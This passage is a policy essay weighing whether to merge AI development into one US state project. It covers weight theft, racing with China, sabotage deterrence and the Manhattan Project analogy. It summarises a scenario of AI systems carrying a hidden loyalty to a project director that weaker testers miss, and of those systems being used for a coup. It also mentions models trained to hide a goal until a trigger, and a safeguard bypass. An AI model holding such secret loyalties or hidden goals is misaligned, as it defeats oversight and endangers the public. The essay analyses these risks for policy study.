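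A state site could make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the site's equipment lets out no more than one megabit per second, copying the weights out would take at least 185 days. A company with millions of customers can't set such a low limit. If its models write a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends out 2 terabytes in under six days. A thief could try to hide the weights in that normal traffic.

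But isolation doesn't stop spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a copy of the American design. Government computers aren't reliably secure either, as the Mythos tests showed.

Combining AI projects into one would also change the risk of model weights being stolen. Suppose there are four projects, each with an independent 10% chance of losing its weights, and a thief needs only one set. The chance that at least one project loses them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A single project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below that. It could afford better security, but foreign agencies would concentrate on it and might start trying to steal its weights earlier, as the research group Forethought points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

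Forethought adds that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. That seems right, and it greatly weakens this argument for a merger. NSPM-11 has already ordered a plan for high-security computing sites, which more than one developer could use.

### The race at home and the race abroad

Competing companies may neglect safety work to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner argues that a single project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to delay a training run if safety tests were inconclusive. Forethought agrees that a merger would reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also slow the companies and teams inside the project might compete.

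Rival developers also have a reason to find one another's mistakes. Researchers at Amazon, for example, found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Nobody outside a single state project would have comparable models or the expertise that comes from building them, and the project's test results would probably be as secret as the NSA's hacking benchmark.

A single project's effect on the American lead over China depends on how China responds. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling its chips would add 12 months to that lead. The project could then spend a year on extra safety work and still be six months ahead. But if China merged its own AI companies and also gained 12 months, the American lead would be six months again, and both countries would reach dangerous systems a year sooner.

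Forethought expects China to speed up its AI development and try harder to steal American model weights, though it admits a chip shortage could prevent China from keeping pace. It also warns that a project created to beat China would face political pressure not to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

A state project would be cautious only if its leaders wanted it to be. In his strategy memo for the Pentagon, Hegseth treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Aschenbrenner fears a similar attitude in companies. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at handling such risks either, but he prefers one because he trusts start-ups even less.

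### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, no chief executive should control it. He adds that governments already have more than enough weapons to seize power, but courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained them.

Gibbons also worries about executives who can release a dangerous model on their own authority. But nationalisation could simply transfer that decision to another person. She points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, a power that most Americans dislike and some members of Congress want to change.

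Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) attacks the central assumption in Aschenbrenner's argument. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup because its leader needs their help. A leader who could replace them with AI systems would no longer need it. Forethought describes three ways this could happen:

- The systems openly obey one person, such as a president who insists that military robots put his orders first.
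- The systems appear to serve the public but secretly obey someone else, such as the head of the project that trained them.
- A few people keep the best systems for themselves and use them to hack, plan or design weapons.

In Forethought's fictional example, the United States merges its AI developers into "Project Prometheus" in 2030. The director replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He then has them build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which pass it on to their successors. Other organisations test the models but miss the loyalty because their own AI is much weaker. The armed forces install the models in drones and tanks, which the director uses to surround the White House.

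The scenario requires AI far more capable than today's. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but Forethought says this deception is still basic and easy to discover. The head of a private company could also carry out the same plot without a state project. A merger would make the plot easier by removing rivals that could detect it, and would leave the armed forces with a single supplier.

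Forethought suggests ways to limit a merged project's power. The project could do only the pretraining and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would fine-tune and sell them. The armed forces could buy from more than one company, and no single person could command enough systems for a coup. But a powerful project might ignore such rules. Competing companies share their models because they have to sell them, while a monopoly would share only under a policy its leaders could change.

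Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is. Its judgement depends partly on putting the risk of disaster from AI escaping human control below 10%. Someone who put that risk at 50% and thought centralisation would halve it could reasonably accept a much greater risk of a coup in return.

Several governments could instead share control. Aschenbrenner's model for this is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research and each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project in more detail, though Forethought doesn't plan to continue most of that work. Allies could check one another only if each had its own staff inside the project and real power to stop it.

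### Sabotage by rivals

A country that expected a rival to gain overwhelming power from an AI project might attack that project first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could begin with covert sabotage, such as bribing an employee to damage equipment. It could then attack the project's computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his colleagues say they are describing this form of deterrence, not recommending attacks.

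A rival would have reason to attack if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the project will succeed if left alone, L is the loss the rival expects in that case, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. A single national project raises p, and probably L as well, because the state would control the result. It also gives the rival an obvious target. Nobody could hide a site that used 18 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant.

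Deterrence is harder to maintain with AI projects than with nuclear weapons. Radar and satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, but one training run looks much like another from the outside, so a government could attack too early or too late. An attack might also achieve little beyond destroying chips, because the project would probably keep copies of its weights elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to train the model.

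Better security could make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. A site that met RAND's Level 5 would protect its weights well, but it would leave a frightened rival government with no option between doing nothing and starting a war.

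### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The wartime atomic bomb project partly supports Aschenbrenner's view that governments move slowly and then all at once. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The committee that followed gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his experiments, worth about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the Americans ignored its report for months and began a full-scale effort only in December.

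Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the state started the Manhattan Project, ran it and understood the science. In AI, companies now have most of the researchers and equipment. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, traces this to the shift of research budgets from the public to the private sector after the Cold War. He points out that the leading figures, once scientists, soldiers and officials, are now businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. An American government that wanted its own project would have to take over a working industry without driving its best people away, which General Leslie Groves never had to do as head of the Manhattan Project.

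The physicists also knew what they were trying to make, a device that would explode, and the Trinity test on July 16, 1945, showed that they had succeeded. No comparable test exists for AGI, because the commission's definition requires a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", and no laboratory can test every task. A project's leaders could argue for years about whether they had succeeded, or whether the next model would be the dangerous one.

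The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb works best for materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only enormous plants could produce in the 1940s, and after the war Congress gave the state a monopoly on both. In a discussion of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, one commenter argues that very large training clusters are a similar bottleneck. That's true of the newest models, since few organisations can buy a million chips. But companies around the world already own millions of chips, better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, and anyone can copy published weights. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, concludes that governments have lost the chance to monopolise the technology, which seems right for everything except frontier models.

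Groves could also keep the work more secret than would be possible now. Most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Aschenbrenner thinks a new project should avoid repeating this, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. A government that took over OpenAI or Google's AI work could still keep the results secret, even though it couldn't hide the takeover.

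The Manhattan Project's secrecy limited dissent. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. Officials kept the petition from him until after the bombing of Hiroshima.

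An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that fear of a rival can keep a project going after the threat has faded. In November 1945, scientists who had built the atomic bombs founded what became the Federation of American Scientists, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). They could campaign openly because the weapon was by then public knowledge. A researcher who objects to a company's plans today can resign, speak to the press or join a competitor. Someone in a single classified project could also resign, but would have nowhere else to do the same work and could go to prison for explaining why they left.
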